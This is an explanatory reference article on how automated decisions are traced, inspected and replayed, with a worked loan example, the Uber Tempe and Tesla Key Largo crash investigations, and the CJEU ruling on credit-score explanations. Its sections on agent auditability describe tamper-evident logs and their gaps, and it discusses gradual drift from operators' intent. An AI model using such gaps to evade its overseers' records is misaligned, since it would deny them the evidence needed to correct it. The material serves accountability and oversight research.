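# Tracing, inspecting and replaying the decisions of automated systems

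## What it means to trace, inspect and replay a decision

An automated decision is a choice that a computer program makes, or largely settles, without a person working through the case. For example, a lender's scoring program refuses a loan, a car's software brakes for an object in the road, or a language model with access to a mailbox sends an email. Afterwards, the loan applicant may want a reason for the refusal, and an engineer may want to know whether the same thing will happen again. Whether anyone can answer them depends on what the system stored when it made the decision.

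A *trace* is a linked record of what happened in one decision, including the inputs, software versions, steps, output and resulting action. The links matter as much as the contents. If a lender keeps applications in one database and approval rules in another, with nothing to connect them, it cannot show which rule was applied to which application.

*Inspection* means examining a system's intermediate states, which are anything it computes or holds between input and output. Examples include the class that a car's software assigns to an object, and an activation, which is a number computed inside a neural network while it processes an input.

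*Replaying* a decision means running the system again from the record with one thing changed to see whether the outcome changes.

### A refused loan

An invented case shows the tools at work. A lender scores applicants with the formula

score = 0.5 × payment history + 0.3 × income + 0.2 × tenure

in which every factor runs from 0 to 1 and tenure stands for time in the current job. One applicant has the values 0.8, 0.4 and 0.5, so the score is 0.40 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.62. In spring the lender approves everyone who reaches 0.60, and the applicant receives a provisional approval. By autumn, when the final application arrives, the threshold stands at 0.65 and the same score leads to a refusal.

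The trace of the two decisions shows the same factors and scores but different thresholds. If the lender had stored only scores and outcomes, its staff would have seen a score of 0.62 approved in one case and refused in the other, and might have looked for a software fault.

Inspection also reveals that the applicant left the tenure field blank and that the program filled in 0.5, its default for missing values, before it computed the score. The default appears only in the intermediate state, so someone reading just the application form and the refusal letter would not find it.

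The applicant's true tenure is 0.9. A replay with that value gives 0.40 + 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.70, an approval.

| Tenure used | Score | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 0.62 | approval | refusal |
| 0.9 (true value) | 0.70 | approval | approval |

Undoing either the higher threshold or the default would therefore reverse the refusal, so an explanation that mentions only the threshold is correct but incomplete. Replay also shows that, with the other factors contributing 0.52 to the score, a tenure of 0.65 is just enough to pass. An applicant whose true tenure was 0.6 would have scored 0.64 without the default, so the lender would have refused that person either way.

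### What a replay needs

The loan score depends on very little. Most systems draw on more, and a decision can in general be written as

y = f(x, v, s, r, e)

Here y is the output, f is the program, and x is the input for the case. The term v covers versions and settings, such as the model, the threshold and the rule for missing values. The term s is state stored from earlier, such as a customer file or an agent's memory. The term r is randomness, and e is responses from outside the system, such as a credit bureau's reply or a clock reading.

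The principle behind the formula comes from ordinary software. *Execution replay and debugging* states that re-execution is deterministic only if the program receives exactly the same input as before, including whatever arrived while it ran. The timing of some inputs matters too, because an interrupt that arrives slightly later can make the program take a different path. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugging tool that applies this principle. It draws a boundary around a group of running processes and records every input that crosses it. It also records every source of nondeterminism inside the boundary, meaning anything that can make the same recorded input give different outputs on different runs. It then re-executes the computation with those recordings.

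A replay is impossible without x, because there is no case to run. If v is missing, the rerun tests the current system instead of the one that made the decision. The lender would then apply the autumn threshold to the spring application and get a refusal that never happened.

A lost or damaged s is harder to notice, because the program runs normally from the wrong starting point. The file-system checker in *Themis* (2026) therefore computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, after every restore and compares it with the original snapshot. The checker does not yet capture one part of r, the random numbers that a processor generates in hardware. The tested programs used none, so their replays were exact, but a program that used them might behave differently on replay. Nobody could then tell whether a changed outcome came from a deliberate change or from chance.

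If e is missing, the rerun has to query external sources again. It receives their current answers instead of the original ones, and a system that can act may repeat an action, such as sending an email.

The choice of where to draw the boundary matters a great deal for language models, because a model run by an outside provider can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats the model call as the one nondeterministic input that can't be removed, and records its output. In the formula, this moves the model from f to e. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) does the same. Its software stores each response under a hash of the request and returns that response when a replay issues an identical request. This makes the replay exact, but it also means that the replay tests only the program around the model.

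### Playback, re-execution and counterfactual replay

Engineers use "replay" for several activities that support different conclusions. *Playback* is stepping through a recorded run using the recorded outputs, without running the model again. For the loan, this means reading off 0.62, 0.65 and "refused". *Re-execution* is running the system again on the recorded inputs and comparing the result with the record, so the lender recalculates the score and checks that it is still 0.62. *Counterfactual replay* is re-execution with one deliberate change, such as setting tenure to 0.9.

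A single replay can combine live execution and playback. In the strict mode of *The Log is the Agent*, the code around the model runs live while the software compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference. The paper calls a replay with no differences proof that the run is reproducible. That holds for the surrounding code, but the model's outputs are played back from the record, so the replay would succeed even if the provider had since withdrawn the model.

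*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes its author's own tool for recording agents, which are language models that act in a loop, calling tools and reading their results. The paper separates replay modes by what each one re-executes. It argues that because providers change their models, simply running an agent again is "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

*Faramesh* (2026) uses "replay" more narrowly, to mean evaluating an agent's past proposals under a new policy without running the model or any tool. The lender could do something similar by applying the 0.65 threshold to all of last spring's scores. This is a counterfactual replay that changes v and holds the model's output fixed. It is safe and takes little compute. It is complete for a loan score but not for an agent, which might have proposed something different after being blocked at its first attempt.

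How exact a replay must be depends on its purpose, as *HyCoR* (2021) points out for backup servers. When one server takes over from another, it is enough that outside clients see identical behaviour. *Replay fidelity* is how closely a replay matches the original run on a stated measure, and the choice of measure can change whether the replay counts as faithful. *Causal Agent Replay* reports the rate at which actions match.

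*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes an agent that handled a synthetic record with a negative trade price in three separate trials and decided to quarantine it each time. In one trial it looked up the exception, consulted earlier fixes twice, queried reference data and escalated the case to a human. In the other two it consulted earlier fixes three times and recorded no escalation. All three trials match when compared by decision, but only two match when compared by the sequence of tools. The difference is serious for an operator who relies on escalation.

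### Four claims that need different evidence

In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) distinguishes four claims: that a record is faithful, that someone has summarised a system's behaviour, that two systems agree, and that the cause of a decision is known. People readily offer evidence for one as if it supported another, and Liu uses an experiment to show why the claims should be kept apart.

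Liu trained groups of eight small neural networks independently on two simple control tasks and converted the log of each network into a set of condition-and-action rules. On average, two rule sets shared 56% of all the rules that appeared in either. Yet in new situations the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, a rate that Liu could not distinguish from chance. The tasks are small and the study covers one method of extracting rules, but a single counterexample is enough to show that similar descriptions do not guarantee similar behavior.

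Re-execution supports the claim that a record is faithful, but, as Liu notes, it cannot establish that the recorder was honest. If the lender overwrote the applicant's true tenure with 0.5 and stored only that value, every rerun would still return 0.62.

*The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web* (2017) addresses this difficulty for web servers. An auditor re-executes the requests, but must rely on the audited server for clock readings and similar values. The auditing software therefore tests these values for plausibility, checking that time does not run backwards and that the process identifier stays constant within a request. The paper gives no rigorous guarantee that such tests catch a server that reports false values, and describes the problem as apparently fundamental.

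Claims about what caused a decision need counterfactual replay, which can test only causes within the recorded part of the process. The loan replay shows that the default value changed the scoring program's decision. Rerunning the formula cannot explain why the lender raised the threshold or why the form accepted a blank field, because those questions concern people and procedures outside the recording.

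### Slow change after deployment

Patterns across many decisions are also worth questioning. In *gradual misalignment*, a deployed system's behaviour drifts from what its operators intend, in steps too small to stand out. Suppose the lender redesigns its web form several times, and each version makes the tenure field a little easier to skip. The share of applications that carry the default rises from 2% to 4%, then to 7%. Every trace is faithful and every refusal follows the rules, but the lender is judging a growing share of applicants on a default value instead of their actual tenure.

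Counting defaults in the traces would reveal the problem in this example. Comparing each month with the previous one would show little. Operators can instead keep a *frozen baseline*, a fixed set of cases and results from an early, accepted version, but it would not help here because the formula is unchanged and applicants in the old cases had mostly filled in the field.

### Where the ideas come from

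The best-known precursor is the flight recorder, which the Australian researcher David Warren invented. Modern data recorders store dozens of measurements several times a second, and a companion device records cockpit sound. Investigators can play back a flight but cannot re-execute it, because a recording cannot reproduce the crew.

Programmers have an easier task, because a processor that receives the same inputs mostly does the same thing. A record-and-replay feature in a VMware product slowed recorded programs by about 5%, according to *Themis*, though VMware later withdrew the feature. O'Callahan and colleagues built rr at Mozilla to debug the Firefox browser, and kept the slowdown below a factor of two on important workloads that do little in parallel. They also say such recordings can be used for forensic analysis of failures in deployed systems.

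In the law-review article *Accountable algorithms* (2017), Kroll and co-authors, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, asked how an organisation could prove that it treats cases alike while keeping parts of its system secret. Their central idea is procedural regularity. *accountable algorithms* (2016), a blog summary of the work, defines this as deciding all cases under one rule, announced in advance and applied consistently.

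A lender can use a cryptographic commitment to publish a sealed version of its rule, which it can open later. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a decision followed the sealed rule without revealing the rule. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a talk abstract, describes audit logs that combine the two so that the public can verify that all decisions were made under the same policy. The public could use such a log to detect an unannounced change of threshold between spring and autumn, but not to detect a problem with the default tenure if the sealed rule included it.

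Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019), in *Decision Provenance*, looked at chains of programs rather than a single program. Researchers already used provenance, the recorded history of a piece of data, to make scientific work reproducible. *Decision provenance* extends this to what they call decision pipelines, which include the inputs to a decision, the decision itself, its later effects and the organisations involved. They were concerned that organisations usually can't trace data beyond their own systems. If the credit bureau sent a wrong payment history, the lender's own trace would show that the calculation was correct, but not that its input was wrong. Records that follow data between organisations could identify the system that caused the harm, and so the organisation that may be liable.

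In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) draw on English administrative law, under which courts review how a public body reached a decision. *Reviewability* requires records of the whole process, from commissioning a system through its design and use to the consequences and any later investigation. They argue that explaining the model alone misses problems that begin elsewhere, such as mistaken assumptions about how staff will use it. They also identify "unwitting opacity", which arises when the people responsible do not think to record something relevant. For example, a lender might log every score but not think to record who raised the threshold or why.

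### What people now ask of agents

Tracing, inspecting and replaying decisions is more pressing for agents, because they take many steps and change things outside themselves. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three terms that people often confuse. Accountability means that someone can determine whether a system complied with policy and who bears responsibility. Auditability is the system property that makes this possible, and auditing is the reconstruction of behaviour from trustworthy evidence. *Auditable Agents* divides auditability into five dimensions.

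| Dimension | Auditor's question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log contains a database call but not the query or the returned data |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log contains a sent email but not the blocked attempt before it |
| Policy checkability | Can compliance be decided? | The log has no field for human approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that acted but not the one that delegated the task |
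| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Anyone with access can alter an entry unnoticed |

For policy checkability, they prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, compliance cannot be determined from the log, however many events it holds. For example, a lender could not check the rule "no refusal may rest on a default value" against a log that stores only final scores.

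Their scheme has four levels of integrity. The first offers no protection. The second is an append-only log, which prevents deletion and reordering. The third is a hash-chained log, which links the entries by fingerprints, so that altering one entry breaks the links after it. The fourth uses digital signatures, which let an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that wrote it. A log is called *tamper-evident* if later changes to an entry can be detected.

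Nian and colleagues found no earlier work that covers all five dimensions, but they assigned the ratings themselves and gave full marks only to their own framework. Added delay seems a weak reason for the gap. They cite a checkpoint between model and tools that wrote signed, hash-chained records and added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while the model itself takes seconds.

The demand also appears in international guidance. After researchers, AI developers and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for safety research, a companion document on agents listed auditability among ten principles of risk management. Under this principle, authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. Developers should log tool calls with their parameters and results, as well as the agent's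 reasoning, including plans it rejected. The document describes emerging practice and is not binding.

These requirements mostly concern traces, though those that extend to reasoning and rejected plans also concern intermediate states. An agent could satisfy all five dimensions and still leave no way to find out what it would have done under other conditions. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) examined a small collection of public and bundled agent traces and found that none met the preconditions for a counterfactual replay, such as one with altered permissions or an altered policy.

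## Two car crashes reconstructed from recorded data

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with experimental driving software, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The car stored what its sensors detected and how the software interpreted it. Unlike the agent traces that Solozobov examined, this record was complete enough for Uber to replay the crash with different software.

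About a year later, a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. That car also recorded what its software had detected, but the plaintiffs needed years to get the data.

### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates the causes of transport accidents without assigning legal blame. At its request, Uber supplied a playback of the sensor and vehicle data, and investigators built a timeline from it. The table below condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The first classification came from radar and the rest from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

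| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, clear of the car | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between next lane and stationary | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
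| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's way | plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way | steering no longer possible, braking held back |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its way | alert sounds, plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it did not predict that she would be in the car's way until 1.5 seconds before impact.

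The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it, and from a goal assigned to its class. For example, the software normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along the lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever Herzberg's classification changed, the software stopped using her tracking history and in effect treated her as an object that had only just appeared.

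Suppose the sensors detect an object 6 metres to the left of the car's path, then 5 metres, then 4. With all three positions, the software can work out that the object is approaching and when it will reach the path. If the object's class changes at the third position, the software has only that position and cannot tell which way the object is moving.

The lost tracking history only partly explains the wrong predictions. The table lists only changes, so the software must have kept the class "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact. It had a tracking history during that second and still predicted that she would travel along the next lane. It seems to have given more weight to the goal it assigned to bicycles than to her movement across the road, although the NTSB notes that the prediction depended on more factors than its table includes. Classifying her correctly as a pedestrian would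 have solved only part of the problem, because the software did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict such a path only from their measured speed, and only if it continued to class them as pedestrians.

The software then applied its braking rules, which treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the operator to step in, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. If the allowed braking could still prevent a crash after that second, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and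 slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

The recorded speeds allow an estimate of the delay's effect. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. With the increase in deceleration limited to 5 m/s³, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum of 7 m/s², but only 1.2 seconds remained. Braking immediately within both limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, and the same maximum deceleration, the impact speed would have been roughly 23 mph. These rough calculations suggest that removing the delay alone would have changed little. The software had already spent more than four seconds without recognising a hazard, which mattered much more.

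### What the video and the speed record would have suggested

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The video from the forward-facing cameras doesn't show her until about two seconds before impact, when her shoes become visible, and the car never brakes hard. Investigators who had only this input and output would probably have concluded that the sensors failed to detect her in the dark, and recommended better sensors.

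The speed record is also misleading on its own. The car slowed from about 45 to 39 mph before it hit her, mostly because the software had planned to slow down for a right turn at the next junction on its route, according to the log of its plans. Without that log, the change in speed looks like a late attempt to brake.

NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found visibility considerably better than in the video, so the video also did not show what a person could have seen. In a test four days after the crash, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague in similar dark clothing, standing just off the median curb, from 637 feet before the impact site. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the result is a best case. The agency also calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend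 before the crash site.

Investigators also checked the operator's account against other records. She said she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her report unusual events. The tablet's log contained no interaction during the last 19 minutes. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. A camera inside the car recorded her looking down from six seconds before impact until about one second before. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

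### Where the decisive states were stored

The Volvo also had factory-fitted recording modules, which stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact. Investigators found the modules' data on the car's movement consistent with Uber's log. The check was important because Uber had supplied the log and had an interest in the outcome. The chief of staff for Uber's test programme sat in the investigation's vehicle automation group, as did a technical adviser from Volvo.

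The cross-check covered only the car's movement. The classifications and predicted paths came from Uber's system, and the Volvo module that normally records driver-assistance functions provided no further data because Uber's software had switched those functions off. An investigator with only the factory recorders could have established how fast the car was going and whether it braked, but not how the software had classified Herzberg.

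Uber's existing records might have revealed some of these problems before the crash. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Searching the logs for objects that the system kept reclassifying might have exposed the tracking fault, if Uber had kept the relevant data.

Uber more clearly missed an opportunity with the interior video. On her first loop of the route that evening, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Uber said that managers checked such footage at random, but it could not document how often. It said most checks followed a report of a possible violation. Those checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year, but investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's footage. The NTSB describes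 long periods of distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation. Regular sampling of the video could have shown whether operators were becoming less attentive as they got used to the car.

### Running the Tempe crash again

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and to brake in an emergency without the one-second delay. When investigators asked what difference these changes would have made, Uber ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. This was a counterfactual replay, with different software and the same recorded input.

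According to the *Vehicle Automation Report* from the NTSB's investigation, Uber reported that the new version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the car originally hit her. It would also have predicted that she would cross in front of the car, and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The agency's final report adds that this would have prevented the crash.

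If Uber's account is accurate, the replay shows that the sensor data contained enough information to recognise Herzberg in time, so neither darkness nor the range of the sensors made the crash unavoidable.

The claim that the car would have avoided Herzberg also depends on simulation. Once the new software brakes, the car is no longer where it was when the sensors made the recording, so the later data no longer matches what they would detect. From then on, a simulation has to supply the car's movement and assume how she would have behaved. The claim depends little on those assumptions here, because the car was still 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds beforehand, and stopping from 45 mph at 7 m/s² takes about 29 metres. It would depend on them much more if the new software had reacted only one second before impact.

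The replay cannot show which change would have saved Herzberg, because Uber tested the September version as a whole, with all the changes mentioned above and others. The new version also recognised her as a pedestrian, which suggests that improvements in perception played a part. To separate the effects, Uber would have had to restore the old behaviours one at a time and replay each version, as the lender in the invented case could undo the threshold and the default separately.

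Running the original software in the same simulation would have been a further check. If it had produced the recorded sequence of classes, there would be more reason to trust the result for the new version. The agency does not mention such a run in either of its two accounts of the replay.

Replaying one crash also cannot show how often the new software would brake unnecessarily, the risk that had led Uber to delay braking. Uber told investigators that false alarms had not increased, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, while the car in Tempe had been travelling at about 45 mph.

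Volvo simulated what its own collision-avoidance system would have done if Uber's software had not switched it off. It ran 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, based on the videos. The car avoided her in 17 of them, because braking delayed it long enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Varying her movement makes the result less dependent on one reconstruction, but Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, ran a physical test by driving the same model of car at a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, which is more cautious than Volvo's figures alone might suggest.

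### The missing snapshot in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S at about 62 mph with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked truck that Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing by.

In such a crash, a Tesla sends the company a *collision snapshot*, which contains camera video and data about what the software perceived. Drawing on court records, Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers received the snapshot and automatically confirmed receipt to the car, which then marked its own copy for deletion. This standard procedure left the company with the only copy that was easy to reach.

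That copy should have been easy to find. An April order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) summarises Tesla's description of its filing system. The system indexes each snapshot under the identifier of the car's Autopilot computer, then unpacks the files and stores them under a second identifier, for the trip. Staff can search by either identifier. Links like these turn separate records into a trace, but the arrangement also means that a search can miss files that still exist.

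Tesla nevertheless said for years that it did not have the snapshot. According to *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026), the company gave the police infotainment data and a single video from the forward-facing camera. Its outside lawyer later wrote to the plaintiffs that the data Tesla had received included neither the crash video nor the snapshot. But David Shoemaker, who managed a team working on Autopilot, testified that Tesla would have received either the complete package or nothing. He thought it most plausible that someone at Tesla had deleted the rest, probably as part of a large batch of files. At the trial, Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the company had the data after all. These accounts are difficult to reconcile and leave it unclear whether Tesla lost the files, lost track of them or did both at different times.

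The copy in the car was also nearly lost. About two months after the crash, a police investigator, David Riso, took the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician with no training in forensic recovery told him that the data was corrupted. The technician signed a declaration that he had never switched the computer on, but Tesla withdrew it after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. According to Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, switching on the computer starts automatic processes, including possible software updates, that can overwrite stored data.

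### How an outsider recovered it

In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the computer from the Florida Highway Patrol, which still had it in storage. They hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking apart Autopilot computers. When Tesla suggested switching the computer on to see what it held, he objected because that could destroy the evidence.

In October 2024 he extracted the data at a police evidence facility in Miami, with Tesla's representatives present. He read the memory chips directly, without Tesla's software. A former Secret Service specialist checked that he followed forensic procedure, and made a copy for each party. All further work could use the copies, so a mistake would not damage the original and each side could verify the other's claimed findings.

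Within minutes of opening a copy on his laptop, the hacker found the snapshot among the files marked for deletion, which the computer had not yet overwritten. He also found log entries showing that the car had sent the snapshot and that Tesla had confirmed its arrival, which contradicted the claim that Tesla had never received the data. The entries could not show what happened to the snapshot on Tesla's servers afterwards.

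He used the snapshot to produce a video overlaid with what the software had detected and planned. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, it shows the software detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The video also shows the software planning a path through the parked truck. Kushner adds that the software had identified the stop sign and the end of the road but did not give a forward collision warning or apply emergency braking.

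As in Tempe, the intermediate states rule out the simple explanation that the software detected nothing. Both sides used them at trial. The plaintiffs argued that the software had identified the danger and failed to warn McGee. Tesla argued that the same video showed he would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

The recording could not establish what the car should have done with that information. A Tesla representative testified that in 2019 the company's automatic emergency braking would not activate in a collision at a T-junction. McGee had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Eight months after the extraction, the parties still disagreed about whether automatic emergency braking had been active, according to a June order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025). A counterfactual replay with the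 accelerator released would have addressed this dispute directly, but it would have required Tesla's 2019 software and a means of running it.

### The verdict and the question of access

In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla's share came to about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jury had also heard about Autopilot's marketing, its weak monitoring of drivers and Tesla's decision not to restrict it to suitable roads, so it is unclear how much the recovered data contributed to the verdict. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over access to the data had probably influenced the jury considerably.

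Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it. In February 2026 she refused to overturn the verdict (Carrier Management, 2026). The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to uphold the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla urged the court to set it aside, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

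Both cars recorded what their software perceived, and the main difference was who could obtain the record. In Tempe, a federal agency asked for the data, and Uber supplied it along with the playback needed to interpret it. In Key Largo, the police accepted Tesla's answer and closed the case. The families' lawyers had to find the computer, get a court order and hire one of the few outsiders who could read its data. Tesla controlled the file format, the servers and the only official tools. An AI company has similar control over the evidence about its own agents.

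The plaintiffs were also lucky that the police had kept the computer for five years, that the deleted files had survived the visit to the service centre, and that the hacker could read the chips without Tesla's help. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he could not extract it today from a car that crashed in the same way.

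## A refused phone contract and the European duty to keep logs

The families in Key Largo needed a court order and a hacker to find out what Tesla's software had detected. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law, gives people affected by certain automated decisions the right to ask the company responsible for an explanation. In February 2025, a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month led the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, to rule on what the explanation must contain. The EU's AI Act adds duties to keep logs, starting in December 2027.

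### A high rating and a refusal

An Austrian mobile phone operator turned down a customer, identified as CK in the court papers, because of her credit standing. It relied on an automated assessment by a credit agency, now named Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her, in the GDPR's words, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

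The agency challenged the order, but in October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had given CK neither the information nor a sufficient reason for withholding it. Although that decision was final, the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, declined to do so because it thought the agency had already told CK enough. She took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert and referred the legal questions to the CJEU.

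Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) advised the CJEU in a non-binding opinion on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. He recounts that the information the agency gave CK showed a particularly high credit rating, but the profile it had generated for her showed no creditworthiness, not even enough for €10 a month.

His opinion does not explain how this happened. He concluded only that the information did not appear to reveal the profiling the agency had carried out. The agency might have calculated a new rating for its reply, using newer data or a newer formula. It might have looked up a different rating from the one the operator received, or described a general method that had not produced her result. A trace linking the rating sent to the operator with its date, data and formula would show which of these happened. Without one, the agency could send CK the wrong explanation by mistake.

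Another Austrian case suggests the problem was not unique. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a complaint from December 2018 against a credit agency that claimed to hold no specific scores for the complainant. During the proceedings, it emerged that the agency had sent companies such scores in 2016 and 2018, indicating very good creditworthiness. Like Tesla with its collision snapshot, the agency had denied having data that existed.

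### What the Court required

According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the main requirement is that the company describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer-law blog, explains that handing over an algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

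The Court reasoned from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and express their point of view, which they can hardly do without understanding the decision. In December 2023, the Court had ruled in *SCHUFA* that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. Without that ruling, the agency could have argued that the operator, which knew only the score, had made the decision.

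The Court also suggested that companies could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual replay. The blog commentary treats this explanation as mandatory, but according to the press release, the Court said only that such information "could in particular be appropriate". Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), also presents it as an option in a letter to the trade association for financial services. The authority warned, however, that a general description of credit scoring would probably not suffice, because the explanation has to concern the individual case, and that it could fine companies that failed to comply.

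If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. PPC Land reports that in the 2018 complaint, the agency had claimed trade secrets without submitting the material, despite the court's repeated requests.

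### How much a counterfactual explanation gives away

The case of the invented lender from the beginning of this reference shows what such an explanation looks like. The applicant scored 0.62 in autumn and needed 0.65. Any one of three changes would have closed the 0.03 gap.

| Factor | Weight | Her value | Value needed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
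| Income | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Tenure | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Each change is the gap divided by the factor's weight. The applicant can use the table without seeing the formula. If she knows that her true tenure is 0.9, she can see from the last row that correcting the recorded value would reverse the refusal.

CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss case note, recommends this kind of explanation. But such an explanation protects a trade secret imperfectly, because anyone who sees all three changes can work out the ratio of the lender's weights. Each weight is inversely proportional to its change, so the ratio is 1/0.06 : 1/0.10 : 1/0.15, or 5 : 3 : 2. One explanation of a more complicated model would reveal less, but a competitor could collect many.

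The lender could protect its formula by disclosing only one of the changes, but it would then choose which one. If it told the applicant only about income, the explanation would be true but would give her no reason to check her tenure. A counterfactual explanation is therefore much more useful when it covers every factor that the company filled in or estimated.

### What the company must have kept

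The ruling concerns explanations and doesn't list the records a company must keep. Those records follow from what the explanation must contain, and the formula y = f(x, v, s, r, e) helps identify them.

The company needs x, the applicant's data as it stood at the time, including where each value came from. It also needs the intermediate states, which are the factors it derived from that data. Richard de la Tour cites earlier case law under which context is essential when a company generates data from other data or from empty fields. The lender's default for a blank tenure field is an example.

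The company also needs v, the version of the formula that produced the result. Suppose the lender changes its weights to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 a month after the refusal, and then answers the applicant's request with the new formula. Payment history and income now contribute 0.44, so the lender tells her that she needed a tenure of 0.70, when 0.65 would have been enough under the formula it used to refuse her.

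The version has to include the rules for converting raw data into factors. According to CDBF, the Vienna court thought CK should learn the intervals within which different data receive the same value. If the lender gave everyone with two to five years in a job a tenure value of 0.5, an applicant in her third year would gain nothing from a fourth, but nobody could tell her that from the value alone.

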